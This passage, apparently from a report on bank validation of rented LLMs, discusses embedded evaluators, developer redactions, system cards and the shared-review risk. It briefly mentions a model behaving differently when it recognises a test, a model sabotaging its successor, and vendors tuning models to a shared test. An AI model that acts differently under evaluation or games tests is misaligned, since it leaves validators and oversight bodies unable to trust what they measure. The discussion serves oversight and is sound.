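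Anthropic could redact any non-public information from both November reports, a wider right than the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier, so the reports are not a clean test of the newer terms. Formal rights are also a poor guide to how much a developer will redact. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their whole review, yet it redacted nothing. They had worked only from the company's internal risk report, though, so they had fewer secrets to reveal.

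There is some evidence that METR's criticism changes what Anthropic writes. In May, METR (2026) revised its review of an earlier risk report to anticipate changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. It is harder to show that criticism changes what a developer builds. Apollo Research (2026) warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

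### What a bank could use from these assessments

An embedded evaluator can help a bank most in checking whether an LLM behaves differently when it recognises a test, which is where the bank's own tests are weakest. An evaluator with access to the model's raw reasoning, its training records and logs of its real use inside the company has a much better chance of finding this out than the bank's validator does.

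The evaluators can also help a bank decide how far to trust a system card. Suppose Transluce reports that OpenAI's tests for deception work well in short exchanges but miss cases in long ones. A bank whose debt-advice chatbot often has conversations of fifty messages would know to discount the published score and test long conversations itself. If METR finds that a developer's public claims are more reassuring than its private ones, the bank has reason to ask that developer for more evidence on other subjects too.

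But a bank cannot learn from any of these assessments how often the LLM omits a missed payment, or whether it repeats a loan officer's opinion. An LLM that poses no danger to humanity might still be very bad at reading payslips. The assessments may not even cover the version that the bank uses. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example, assessed companies rather than particular models, because a company's most capable model may be one it has not released. A bank can therefore use the report only as background in its validation file.

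A bank that cites such an assessment should therefore record which version of the model it covered, what the evaluator could not see and what the developer redacted. The statement "independent experts have reviewed the model" would mislead a credit committee if those experts had studied only whether the model might sabotage its successor, not how it performs in lending.

Banks may have more influence as customers than as validators. A large bank could require in its contract that the developer keep embedded evaluators and tell the bank when those evaluators report a serious fault. A small bank has little chance of getting these terms on its own.

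### Could banks share the work?

If twenty banks rent the same LLM, testing how well it reads payslips twenty times is wasteful. The banks could pay a common body to test every new version, warn members about unannounced changes and negotiate with the vendor. SR 26-2 permits outside validation of the vendor models it covers, provided the bank oversees the work and integrates it with its own. Each bank would still have to test the LLM with its own instructions, documents and users' habits, because the common body would not know them.

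The danger is that all twenty banks would then depend on one assessment. Suppose a single review has a 20% chance of missing a particular fault:

| Arrangement | Banks that miss the fault, on average | Chance that all 20 miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 separate reviews | 4 | Almost zero |
| One shared review | 4 | 20% |
| One better shared review that misses 10% | 2 | 10% |

Sharing a review of the same quality leaves the average unchanged, but the failures happen at every bank at once. A better-funded shared review halves the average but leaves a one in ten chance that every bank has the same unknown fault. An individual bank would probably prefer the third row, but a supervisor might not, because twenty banks that all underestimate the same kind of borrower could get into trouble together.

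The first row is too optimistic because it assumes the reviews are independent. Banks that copy the same published methods, or grade answers with the same LLM judge, will tend to miss the same faults. One bank's review also helps other banks only if someone shares the findings, and banks have been reluctant to publish their results.

Vendors would tune their models to a shared test as well. A vendor has little reason to train its model on one bank's questions, but it has more reason to train for a test that decides whether twenty banks renew their contracts. The common body would have to withhold its questions and replace them often.

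Banks could keep much of the time saving and reduce the risk by sharing the faults they find as well as their conclusions. The common body would run the basic tests. Each bank would use some of the time it saved to run tests of its own design, without showing them to the others beforehand, and would report any fault to all members. If five banks each had a 20% chance of missing a fault, and their errors were independent, the chance that all five would miss it is about 0.03%. Real errors overlap, so the true figure would be higher, but the banks would no longer depend on a single review.

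Even with excellent validation, all twenty banks would still depend on the same LLM. A bad update or the vendor's decision to withdraw the model could affect them all at once. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank's internal reports on AI may include concentrations under the OCC's framework. Each bank can count how many of its own systems rely on one vendor, but only a supervisor can add up the totals across banks.
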